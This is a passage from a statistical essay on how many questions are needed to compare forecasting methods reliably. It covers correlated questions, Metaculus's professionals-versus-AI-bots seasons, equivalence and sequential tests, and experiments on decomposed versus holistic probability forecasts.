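The remedy is to test over several separate periods. In the coin example, a forecaster who always says 2/3 beats one who always says 1/2 in half of all periods. Over three periods of equal length, each with a new hidden coin, the first forecaster comes out ahead overall only one time in eight. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 31 periods, however many flips each contains. Real elections don't usually affect every question as strongly as the hidden coin affects every flip, so real comparisons should need fewer periods.

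Paleka and colleagues add that the forecasts must start from different dates. Questions that resolve in 2025 and 2026 still all depend on the outcome of the 2024 election if the forecaster answers them in September 2024. The automatic workflow behind *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* can generate questions dated to any past day its news archive covers, and has produced a set of 532 questions dated 1 March 2026, four months before the main set. But Paleka and colleagues note that the span of usable dates after AI models' training data ends is shrinking.

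### What automatic question generation adds

Questions are no longer scarce. Li and colleagues drew their sample from more than 600,000 resolved questions on the prediction market Polymarket, and AI systems can now write new questions from news articles. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates up to three per article.

Good questions are harder to produce. Bosse and colleagues got their 1,499 questions by having AI agents draft 14,073 from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and then filtering out the weak, ambiguous and duplicate ones. *FutureSim* (2026), which asks for short answers instead of yes or no, kept 330 questions from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles. Automation also saves work in resolving questions. Bosse and colleagues' expert took an average of 13 minutes to resolve one by hand, so the full set would take about 325 hours.

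Bosse and colleagues list independent outcomes among their goals, and they checked for repetition by having an AI model compare random pairs of questions within each topic. It rated 70% of the pairs completely different and only 2% quite similar. But questions about different things can still depend on the same event. For example, the set included questions on whether a US government shutdown would last at least five days and whether states would pay to keep national parks open during one. A shutdown also stopped the data collection that another question needed, so the expert annulled that question.

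All the questions were due to resolve within the same eleven weeks, and 121 of them concerned diplomacy over the Gaza war. If the differences between two oversight schemes' scores on those 121 questions had a correlation of 0.05, they would count as only 17 independent questions. A correlation of 0.01 within each of the 12 topics, and none between topics, would reduce the whole set from 1,499 questions to the equivalent of about 540. Nobody has published these correlations for two oversight schemes on these questions, so the figures show only how sensitive the effective sample size is to correlation.

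Questions made from templates carry a greater risk of correlation. Paleka and colleagues found that 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, came from one database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. Another 509 asked whether a given share price would be higher on a later date, and shares tend to rise and fall together. If the outcomes of those 509 questions have a correlation of 0.2, and one scheme's probability of a rise is always higher than the other's by the same amount, they provide about as much information as five independent questions.

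If the questions in a set have a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 of them count as 91 independent questions and 10,000 count as 99. The extra 9,000 add only 8, while 100 questions from an unrelated period would add about 50. A researcher who can generate questions easily should therefore spread them over as many events and starting dates as possible. Within one period, if questions from the same article have a correlation of 0.3, 500 questions from 500 unrelated articles count for more than twice as much as five from each of 100 articles.

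## What about a hundred questions showed in real tournaments

Metaculus has compared AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters in six seasons, the first in the third quarter of 2024 and the latest in summer 2026. Both teams answer the same questions, and a paired test compares their scores, so the results show how well the sample-size formulas work on real forecasts, although neither team is an oversight scheme.

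### How the comparison works

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes a spring 2026 tournament with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Professional forecasters answered 99 of these questions, chosen more or less at random. They had three days per question and could discuss it with each other. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

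Metaculus chose ten bots for the team by their scores on questions the professionals did not answer. In Q4 2024, the team selected under an earlier rule had only one bot, pgodzinai, built by the software engineer Phil Godzin.

The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. This is the difference between their log scores, multiplied by 100, with a positive number favouring the bots. If the professionals had given the drug's approval 0.70 and the bots 0.60, the bots would score −15 after an approval and +29 after a refusal. If 0.70 is the right probability, the bots' expected score is −2.2.

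| Season | Questions | Bots' average score, with 95% interval | Standard deviation per question | Smallest gap detectable at 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 96 (weighted) | −8.9 [−18.8, 1] | 49 | 14 |
| Q2 2025 | 93 | −20.03 [−28.63, −11.41] | 42 | 12 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 [−4.87, 2.37] | 18 | 5 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published intervals. Only the Q4 2024 set, which Metaculus weighted for correlation, consists entirely of yes-or-no questions. The Q2 2025 set had 55 yes-or-no, 17 multiple-choice and 21 numeric questions, and the spring 2026 set had 63, 9 and 27. In Metaculus's results for the yes-or-no questions alone, the bots averaged −14.8 in Q2 2025 and −2.5 in spring 2026, though Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from such small subsets.

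### The smallest gap each season could detect

With this many questions, a 95% interval extends about 1.98 standard errors each way. The Q4 interval extends 9.9 points each way, so its standard error is 5.0 points. A gap must be 2.80 standard errors, or 14 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

A gap of 14 points is large. On questions where the correct probability is 50%, a perfect forecaster would gain that much over one who was always 25 percentage points off. The Brier formula gave a similar figure, 28 percentage points, for 100 such questions. The spring season's results could have revealed a forecaster who was about 16 percentage points off.

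If the professionals' real advantage in Q4 was the 8.9 points observed, a season like that one would reach significance only about 43% of the time. Whether the Q4 result was significant also depended on the choice of test. Metaculus reported a two-sided p-value of 0.079 for Q4, but it used one-sided tests in its reports on Q2 2025 and spring 2026. A one-sided test would have given Q4 a p-value of about 0.04, which would have counted as a significant win for the professionals. Metaculus chose its Q4 method before the questions resolved, so it did not pick the test to suit the result.

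### Why the spring interval is so much narrower

The number of questions hardly changed between seasons, so the narrower interval must come from less scatter in the score differences. With log scores, the standard deviation of the difference on a yes-or-no question is the gap between the two forecasts' log odds multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes. On questions near 50%, the Q4 scatter corresponds to forecasts about as far apart as 50% and 73%, and the spring scatter to 50% and 59%.

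Individual questions support this explanation. One Q4 question was whether Miami's lowest temperature in December would stay at or above Anchorage's highest. The bot gave yes a 12% chance and the professionals gave it 86%. The answer was yes, so the bot lost 197 points. One score that extreme would have raised the spring standard deviation above 18 even if the other 98 scores had been identical.

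Smaller disagreement is the most likely cause. Two other explanations fit less well: Metaculus deliberately gave the professionals harder questions in Q4, and a single bot's forecasts are more erratic than the median of ten bots' forecasts. In Q2 2025, the scatter was still 42 even though the questions were a random sample and the bot team had ten members.

Some of the narrowing may still be luck. Suppose the bots give an event a 1% chance and the professionals give it 10%. If it doesn't happen, the bots gain 9.5 points, and if it does, they lose 230. If no such event happens in a season, the interval will be narrow and understate the risk in the bots' forecasts.

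The theory also predicts the size of the gap. When one side is exactly right and the other's errors are small, the log-score edge is half the variance of the score difference. In spring, the standard deviation of that difference was 0.18 in ordinary log-score units, which gives an edge of 0.18² ÷ 2 = 0.016, or 1.6 points. The observed gap was 1.25 points. For Q4, the predicted gap is 12 points, well within the interval around the observed 8.9.

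The rule fails for Q2 2025, when it predicts a lead of 8.7 points but the professionals won by 20. The forecasting errors may have been too large for the rule's approximation, which underestimates the gap when the worse side hedges on near-certain questions. For example, if the correct probability is 90%, a forecast of 50% loses 37 points on average, but the rule gives 22. Another possible explanation is that the professionals and the bots erred in the same direction, the bots by more.

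If the rule does hold for spring, perfect professionals would have led by only 1.6 points, while that season had only enough questions to reliably detect a lead of 5 points. Detecting the smaller lead would take about 950 questions. As the bots' forecasts get closer to the professionals', a hundred questions become less adequate, even though the interval gets narrower.

### The Nvidia question

Another Q4 question was whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024. Nvidia was then worth about $3.6 trillion, and the professionals put the probability at 72%. The bot stated in its comments that Nvidia was worth $1.2 trillion, and it put the probability at 3%. The answer was no, so the bot gained 124 points by relying on a false figure.

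Had Nvidia finished first, the bot would have lost 318 points. If 72% was the right probability, the bot's forecast would have lost 194 points on average, with a 28% chance of the large gain it actually made.

That one outcome may have determined whether the professionals' lead that season was statistically significant. If the question carried full weight, a yes would have moved the bot's average from −8.9 to about −13.5, with an interval of roughly −25 to −2, which excludes zero.

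Picking out a season's most extreme results afterwards can mislead in either direction, because they will look very unlikely under the probabilities of whichever side lost on them. Metaculus listed the five questions that most hurt the bot's score, all of which resolved yes, and calculated that the chance of this was less than 1 in 1,000 if the bot's probabilities were right. But the five questions that most helped the bot's score all resolved no, and by the same calculation the chance of that was about 1 in 2,000 if the professionals' probabilities were right.

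Counting wins is no safer, because a count of wins isn't a proper score. A forecaster who gives 98% to events with a 90% chance will beat the right forecast nine times out of ten, by 8.5 points each time, but lose by 161 points the tenth time, for an average loss of 8.4 points per question. In spring 2026 the professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions, which is significant at the 1% level if each question is treated as a coin flip. But Metaculus noted that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the professionals'.

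### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

The spring interval includes zero, but it also includes a professional lead of 4.8 points. Metaculus wrote that the result "should not be confused with a tie".

The summer 2026 result was even closer to zero. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. But those figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. The summer season could reliably have detected only a gap of about 9 points or more, so it is weaker evidence of equality than the spring season.

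The evidence that the bots improved is stronger. Their score rose by 18.8 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, about four times the standard error of that change. It rose one more point by summer, but that could easily be noise (Wilson's p-value is 0.784).

Other organisations face the same problem in interpreting their results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. High p-values can't establish parity, because a test with too few questions would also produce them, though the systems may well be at parity. The Institute added that it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions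 in 2024 and was relying on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

An equivalence test can provide evidence that two schemes perform equally well. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest gap that would make no practical difference, and then tests separately whether the first scheme could be worse or better than the second by more than that. If the researcher can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, the schemes count as equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin.

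For spring 2026, the 90% interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8, so the teams would pass with a margin of 5 points. They would fail in summer because the interval runs from about −5.6 to 5.0, even though the observed gap was smaller than in spring. Metaculus set no margin in advance, so these results are only illustrations.

A margin of 5 points is also wide enough that a perfect forecaster would count as equivalent to one who is 15 percentage points off on every 50% question. A margin of 2 points corresponds to errors of 10 percentage points, which a supervisor might well care about. Even if two schemes were exactly equal on average and differed from question to question as little as the spring teams did, they would need about 700 questions for an 80% chance of passing at that margin.

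With enough questions, two schemes can differ by a statistically significant amount and still be close enough to count as equivalent. For example, if the equivalence margin is 2, an interval for the difference from −1.5 to −0.5 excludes zero but stays within the margin.

### Why the best of many looks better than it is

The top ten bots in spring 2026 averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points against the other bots, with 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide. If all 173 entrants had been equally skilled, and luck had affected their averages independently and by as much as those intervals imply, the luckiest would still have averaged about six points above the field. That isn't enough to explain the winner's 18.9, but it is as large as the gap between the highest and lowest averages in the top ten. Some of the winner's lead is therefore probably luck, and the lead would probably shrink if the tournament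 were repeated.

Choosing the bot team on one set of questions and testing it on another removes this bias, because the luck that helps a bot get chosen doesn't raise its score on the second set. A researcher with twenty prompts for decomposed forecasting can likewise choose a prompt on one batch of questions and compare it with holistic forecasting on a fresh batch.

A researcher who wants to judge every prompt separately needs a stricter significance level. At the 5% level, twenty independent tests of prompts that make no difference have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. Metaculus faced this problem when it tested whether 33 features of the bots, such as which AI model they used, were related to their scores. Four had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

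The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For ten comparisons, this raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors, so each comparison needs about 70% more questions for the same power. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It suits a search for promising ideas better than a final choice between two schemes.

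Several comparisons that point the same way can also be stronger evidence than one. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight AI models at both a standard setting and one with more reasoning, and all eight scored higher with more reasoning. If the extra reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. But every pair answered the same questions, so outcomes that happened to favour more reasoning could have helped all eight at once.

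### Checking the results as questions resolve

Few researchers will wait for the last question to resolve before looking at the results. If they run an ordinary 5% test after every 20 questions, up to 100, and stop at the first significant result, they will get a false positive about 14% of the time.

*Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) replaces the p-value with an e-value, which works like the winnings from a bet. To test the hypothesis that Scheme B is at least as good as Scheme A, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on A before each question resolves. The possible score differences set the odds. On the drug question, the gambler stakes 0.13, winning 0.07 if the drug is approved and losing the stake if it is refused. If the schemes are equally good, the probability of approval is 0.65 and the bet is fair.

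A gambler who makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 times the starting money. The researcher can therefore check the total after every question and reject the hypothesis once it reaches that level, without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

If the right probability is 0.70, the money grows fastest when the gambler stakes a seventh of it each time, so that an approval multiplies it by 1.08 and a refusal by 0.86. With that stake, on a long series of such questions, half of all comparisons would reach 20 within about 420 questions, and 80% within about 770. A one-sided test that checks the results only once, at the end, needs about 520 questions for 80% power. Being able to stop early therefore saves questions in many comparisons but reduces power in a study with a fixed limit. A researcher who doesn't know the best stake will usually need more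 questions.

Choe and Ramdas offer an alternative that also shows the size of the gap. Their confidence sequence gives a new interval after each result, with a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average difference up to that point. They used it to compare forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds over 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019.

Henzi and Ziegel test whether one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every occasion. If one scheme is better overall but worse on some topics, that hypothesis is false whichever scheme is assumed to be at least as good. Choe and Ramdas test average performance over time, which is closer to what a supervisor choosing a single scheme needs to know.

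Correlated questions can undermine either method. Suppose an election settles thirty questions, and ten have already resolved in A's favour. Anyone who knows those results can guess how the other twenty will go, so bets on them are no longer fair, even if the schemes are equally good. The researcher should treat all thirty as a single bet, settled when the last one resolves.

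## What experiments on decomposed and holistic forecasts could detect

Metaculus's tournaments compared teams of forecasters. Several other experiments have tested whether splitting a question helps by comparing decomposed forecasts with holistic ones, but most had too few questions to detect an advantage of realistic size.

### How steps combine into one probability

Suppose the forecaster splits the drug question into three steps: the company files its application by the end of March (0.80), the regulator accepts it for review (0.95), and the regulator approves the drug by 31 December (0.79). Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The three probabilities multiply to 0.60, the same decomposed forecast as before.

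If the right answers are 0.85, 0.97 and 0.85, the right product is 0.70. Each of the forecaster's answers was too low by at most six points, but together these errors made the final forecast ten points too low. Errors in opposite directions can cancel. Answers of 0.90, 0.97 and 0.80 also give 0.70, although the first is five points too high and the last five points too low.

Suppose a forecast is the product of three answers, each typically off by 6% of its value. If the errors are independent, the product is typically off by √3 × 6%, or about 10%, which is seven points on a forecast of 0.70. If the errors always go in the same direction, the product is off by about 18%, or nearly 13 points. Splitting a question into three steps therefore improves accuracy only if the relative error on each step is less than 58% of the relative error on a holistic forecast, or less than a third of it when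 the errors always go in the same direction. MacGregor's chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

Critics of the method expect the product to be too low, partly because small underestimates at each step compound. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, and ten at 0.99 give 0.90, yet few people can tell a 95% chance from a 99% chance. The product also leaves out any way the event could happen without one of the steps. If an April filing still had a 10% chance of approval by the deadline, the forecaster would have to add 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 to the product.

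Weighted averages are less sensitive to errors in their parts. A forecaster could judge the drug's chances separately for a good and a bad trial result, then weight the two answers by how likely each result is. If the results are equally likely and each answer is independently off by ten points, the average is typically off by about seven. However, adding scenarios means judging more weights. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) analyses how the number of scenarios affects the forecast's precision.

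### What research on human judgment found

The best evidence for decomposition comes from estimates of quantities. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) expected multiplying component estimates to help only when the quantity was both extreme and uncertain. They reanalysed two published studies and found that it improved accuracy on nine problems of that kind, but not on six others. In their new experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Decomposition again helped with extreme and uncertain values, but it often made other estimates less accurate.

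A probability of 0.70 is uncertain but not extreme, so these results give little reason to expect a benefit on the drug question. They might apply better to very unlikely events, but the experiments included no forecasts of such events.

niplav (2024), an independent writer, reviewed the evidence on yes-or-no forecasts and found it weak. The review relies on a 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues, who reported that few studies had compared decomposed forecasts with a control group making holistic ones. Some that did found a benefit, but they split sales-like series into trend, season and random variation, which is quite different from multiplying probabilities. The survey also cites a warning from Goodwin and Wright that decomposition can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the extra questions tire people out. Someone with a reasonable sense of how often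 drugs win approval may have no idea how often regulators refuse to review a file.

niplav suggested that four forecasters could test the method in under six hours, by making 70 forecasts of 20 minutes each and choosing at random whether to decompose. That would give about 35 forecasts per method. With a standard deviation of 0.25 per Brier score, the smallest edge such a test would have an 80% chance of detecting is 0.17. The entire gap between always saying 50% and the best AI forecasts on Bosse and colleagues' questions is only 0.12.

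### Experiments with language models

Many AI forecasters split their research into several search queries but still judge the question as a whole, so their results don't help compare decomposed and holistic forecasts. The relevant experiments change how the model reasons to a probability.

niplav ran one with GPT-4 on 100 Metaculus questions. The direct forecasts had an average log score of 0.439, where lower is better, and the multiplied ones 0.206. niplav gave no interval. If the score differences scattered as much as they did in Metaculus's Q4 2024 season, 100 questions could detect an edge of 0.14, so the gap is probably not luck. But the direct prompt told the model to give a number and nothing else, while the other prompt had it write out its reasoning. niplav suspected that thinking at greater length explained the gain, and put a 55% chance on a plain instruction to think step by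 step doing better still.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* tried both kinds of instruction. Four models from 2024 answered 100 questions without searching the web, under a minimal control prompt and 37 alternatives. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the average Brier score by 0.016, while a prompt called Event Decomposition worsened it by 0.002. The direction of the difference fits niplav's guess, but the study didn't test that difference directly.

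A second round used the same questions and six models. One prompt, written by superforecasters, asked the model to name two or three related statements, give the odds of the event if each were true, and then make a final forecast. This prompt comes closest to a decomposition in which the model chooses its own sub-questions, and it did clearly worse than the control.

The most direct test is by Bosse and colleagues. For 500 of their questions, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast each one. Gemini 3 Pro was then given all of this and made the final forecast. The Brier score was 0.132 with the sub-questions and 0.141 without them.

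The table gives the change in Brier score, where a negative value means the added structure helped. The smallest detectable edge is 2.80 standard errors.

| Added structure | Questions | Change | 95% interval | Smallest detectable edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event Decomposition prompt | 100 | +0.002 | −0.011 to 0.015 | 0.018 |
| Time Decomposition prompt | 100 | −0.013 | −0.028 to 0.002 | 0.021 |
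| Fermi Estimate prompt | 100 | +0.004 | −0.011 to 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Bayesian Reasoning prompt | 100 | +0.025 | 0.008 to 0.042 | 0.024 |
| Superforecasters' conditional-odds prompt | 100 | +0.023 | 0.012 to 0.034 | 0.015 |
| Sub-questions (Bosse and colleagues) | 500 | −0.009 | −0.020 to 0.002 | 0.016 |

The intervals follow from the published standard deviations, test statistics and bootstrap results. The prompt intervals are too narrow because they treat several models' answers to the same question as independent. If the four models' score differences have a correlation of 0.5, the smallest advantage that the Event Decomposition test could detect rises from 0.018 to 0.029.

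In Bosse and colleagues' study, the sub-question forecasts did better in 94.4% of bootstrap samples. They call this improvement significant, but it corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.11, above the usual 0.05 threshold. If the true improvement is 0.009, a study of that size would detect it 36% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,550 questions.

Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the sub-questions came with extra research, which the agents did two days after the main research, and the model combined the answers by judgment instead of multiplying them. Sub-questions made the forecasts better calibrated, which improved the score by 0.018, but slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't, which worsened it by 0.008. Because the models' forecasts tended to be too high, a simple downward correction might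 have helped as much.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested an agent that rewrites a structured summary after each search, recording its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. Murphy compared agents with and without the summary on 400 questions, averaging five runs each, and reported the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. The summary raised the index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro (interval 1.95 to 4.25) and by 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash (1.12 to 3.02). For GPT-5.4, the change was −0.4 (−0.86 to 0.002). The smallest detectable edges for the three models were about 1.6, 1.4 and 0.6 points, so the experiment was large enough to detect both Gemini gains. Because the agent never answers separate sub-questions, these gains are evidence for keeping good notes rather than for decomposition.

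Murphy also tried something closer to a formal decomposition. A model rated how typical each batch of evidence would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not, and a formula multiplied together the ratios of the two ratings. The best version had to cut each batch's weight to 35%, because overlapping evidence would otherwise be counted several times. On 80 questions with the same evidence, it had a Brier score of about 0.117, against 0.088 when the model updated its own probability. Murphy gives no interval for this gap of about 0.029. With the scatter implied by Bosse and colleagues' result, 80 questions could reliably detect only a gap of 0.04 or more.

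Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, report a larger gain from a similar kind of summary. An untrained Qwen model improved from 0.221 to 0.193 on 126 prediction-market questions from a single week. They give no interval for the improvement. With the same assumed scatter, the smallest detectable edge is 0.032, slightly more than the 0.028 gain.

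The same authors checked 150 runs on 30 questions by hand and found that runs with flawed reasoning predicted the outcome correctly about as often as sound ones. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. This conclusion is too strong, because even if the runs were independent and half of them were flawed, the check could reliably detect only accuracy gaps of about 21 percentage points or more.

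Choosing the sub-questions is also difficult. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to name in advance the factual questions on which their own forecasts would disagree, then compared pairs of finished forecasts to find the actual disagreements. On 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions, the two lists overlapped less than they would have with randomly shuffled labels. For one game, a model expected free throws to matter, but its forecasts differed over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. This suggests that sub-questions written in advance will often miss whatever makes a model's answers vary. The comparison does not test accuracy, since forecasts can agree on a point and all be wrong.

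### Noise that the schemes make themselves

Two people following the same scheme will give different probabilities, and so will two runs of the same model. This variation adds to the noise in a comparison. A researcher can collect several runs per question, but even many runs will not make up for a short list of questions.

Let Dᵢₖ be the score difference on question i in run k. It has three parts:

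Dᵢₖ = δ + uᵢ + eᵢₖ

Here δ is the edge, uᵢ is whatever all runs on question i share, and eᵢₖ is what changes from run to run. Call the variance of the shared part ω² and that of the changing part τ². Averaging K runs divides τ² by K but leaves ω² alone, because every run contains the same uᵢ. Averaging over N independent questions then divides everything by N, so the variance of the mean difference is

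(ω² + τ²/K) ÷ N

Miller derives a version of this with a separate number of runs for each model. The outcome belongs to the shared part. If the regulator approves the drug, a hundred runs of each scheme are all scored against that one decision.

Bosse and colleagues' result implies a variance of about 0.016 per question. Suppose 0.010 of that is shared and 0.006 comes from the runs.

| Questions | Runs per question | Forecasts per scheme | Smallest detectable edge |
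|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.0158 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 0.0133 |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 0.0126 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.0071 |

With 500 questions, the smallest detectable edge is at least 0.0125, however many times the forecasts are repeated. Using 2,500 forecasts on new questions instead of repeats lowers it to 0.0071.

Advice from ordinary AI testing can mislead when applied to forecasting questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models take the same test, variation between runs is usually the larger part of the noise. On a set of 164 programming problems, pairing results by problem and averaging over runs cut the gap needed for significance from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Forecasting questions don't have fixed correct answers as programming problems do, so the luck of the outcome adds to the noise that both forecasts share.

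Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it nearly always gives its most likely answer, doesn't solve the problem either. Miller advises against it because it can turn run noise into differences between questions, which averaging over repeated runs can't remove. In one of Miller's examples, it triples the variance that would remain even with unlimited runs per question.

A pilot study with at least two runs per question can estimate both parts. The variance between runs on the same question gives τ². The variance of the questions' averages, minus τ²/K, gives ω².

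Each human forecaster should see a question under only one scheme, chosen at random. A model can answer the same question twice with no memory of the first attempt, but a person who has just given a holistic forecast of 0.70 will be drawn towards that number when multiplying the probabilities of the steps. With this design, differences between people become part of the run noise. The analysis also has to allow for correlation within each person's answers, because one person's habits affect all of their forecasts.

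### Why several holistic forecasts are the fair rival

Averaging repeated forecasts can also improve a scheme. For any set of forecasts on one question, the average of their Brier scores equals the Brier score of the average forecast plus the variance of the forecasts. The average forecast therefore never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average.

Murphy describes five runs that forecast whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The forecasts had a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The site did not display the name by then, so the mean forecast scored 0.32, which was better than the average score of the five separate forecasts, about 0.36. The best run scored 0.08, with a forecast of 0.28 that took into account the site's use of fixed map images.

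The BIN model explains which forecasting errors averaging can and can't reduce. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, attribute differences in accuracy to three things. Bias is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the part of a forecast's variation that follows the outcome, and noise is the part that doesn't. Their example is forecasting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. The last column of the table shows the result when many forecasters of the same kind average their answers, with each noisy forecaster misled by a different toss.

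| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier score alone | Brier score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Bias: thinks heads has a 60% chance | 0.36 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Information: has seen the first toss | 0 or 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Noise: mistakes an unrelated toss for the first | 0 or 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.188 |

Averaging removes only the noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues report in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of real forecasts also works almost entirely by reducing noise. In tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, Satopää and colleagues found that training, teamwork and the selection of top performers all worked mainly by reducing noise too.

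A decomposed forecast usually costs more than a holistic one. If it takes four calls to a model, the same money buys four holistic forecasts. If single forecasts vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, averaging K of them improves the expected Brier score by s²(1 − 1/K). For Murphy's Gemini agents without the structured summary, s was about 0.10 on market questions, so averaging four runs would gain 0.0075, nearly as much as Bosse and colleagues gained from sub-questions. Their final forecasts probably varied less, because the research was fixed, but their baseline was a single call, so a reduction in noise could still explain the gain.

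It is hard to improve on a plain average of forecasts. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that single runs were unstable and that many elaborate ways of combining them did no better than the mean. Having a model read all the forecasts and choose a final number did substantially worse, because it gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results from a supervising model that searched for facts to settle disagreements, but Murphy found that method worse than the mean on a different set of questions.

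If a decomposition beats the average of holistic forecasts made with the same resources, it must be adding information, reducing bias or removing noise more efficiently. A supervisor should respond differently to each, since adjusting the final probabilities can often correct bias easily. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies the BIN model to language models trained with different scores as rewards. Overall gains were similar, but they came from different mixtures of the three effects. Training on the Brier score mainly added information, while training on the log score produced the least noise.

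### An adequate experiment for the drug question

Suppose a supervisor wants to know how an AI model should forecast events that happen in stages, such as drug approvals and court rulings. The model could estimate the probability of each stage and multiply them, or it could estimate the probability of the final outcome directly. A sensible minimum difference to test for is 0.01 in average Brier score, which is how much a forecast's expected score worsens when its probability is off by ten percentage points. This is also close to the gain that Bosse and colleagues observed.

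Both schemes should receive the same research file on each question, gathered on the same day. In the decomposed scheme, the model uses one call to list three steps and estimate the chance of success by any other route. It uses three more calls to estimate the steps' conditional probabilities, and a program multiplies these and adds the chance of another route succeeding. In the holistic scheme, the model estimates the probability for the whole question in four separate calls, and the program averages the estimates. Both schemes use four calls, but one could still produce far more text, so both need the same limit on total text. If the decomposed scheme may run extra searches for its steps, the holistic scheme should be allowed as many.

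The pilot is meant to measure noise. It uses 100 questions that will not appear in the main study, with three complete repeats of each scheme. It could reliably detect only an edge of 0.03 or more, so the researcher shouldn't drop a scheme because it did badly in the pilot.

If the pilot estimates are 0.010 for ω² and 0.004 for τ², the sample-size formula gives about 1,100 questions with one repeat, 940 with two and 850 with five. Two repeats are a reasonable compromise. The researcher should score each repeat separately and then average the scores, because averaging the forecasts would create an eight-call scheme that the supervisor doesn't intend to use.

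| Allowance | Calculation | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of 0.01 at 80% power, two repeats | 7.85 × 0.012 ÷ 0.01² | 942 |
| The pilot may have understated the variance | × 1.2 | 1,130 |
| Groups of four related questions, correlation 0.1 | × 1.3 | 1,470 |
| 4% of questions annulled | ÷ 0.96 | 1,530 |

That is about the size of Bosse and colleagues' full set, though only some of their questions unfold in stages. Li and colleagues tested models on a sample of 3,000 resolved market questions, so the number is achievable. The questions should start on several dates, months apart, so that no single event affects most of them.

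Before the first question resolves, the researcher writes down the main comparison (decomposed against averaged holistic), the score (Brier), the test (two-sided, at the 5% level) and the groups for the clustered standard errors. The prompt study shows why there should be only one main analysis. It registered two in advance, and after correction for multiple tests, three prompts beat the control in one analysis and none did in the other.

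The plan also needs a rule for failed runs. In one of Murphy's early tests, a model submitted a forecast on only 6% of market questions without the structured summary and on 82% with it. Failed runs without the summary were scored as forecasts of 50%, so much of the apparent improvement in forecasting came from finishing the task. A fair rule is to retry a failed run a fixed number of times and then use the same fallback forecast for both schemes.

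The remaining analyses are secondary. Scoring the four holistic calls individually shows how much averaging them helped, and requires no further calls. Applying a bias correction, fitted to the pilot questions, to both schemes shows whether a lead remains after recalibration. If the main result is not significant, the researcher can test for equivalence with a margin of 0.01, which two truly equal schemes would have about a 75% chance of passing.

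The experiment takes much more work with human forecasters. If people using the same scheme typically differ from their shared average by 15 points, τ² is about 0.025, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes some 2,760 questions before any allowances. With one person per scheme answering each question, at 20 minutes per forecast, that is about 1,840 hours. Using two people per scheme would reduce the number of questions to about 1,770 but raise the total to nearly 2,400 hours.

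## Scoring against a later crowd forecast instead of waiting for the outcome

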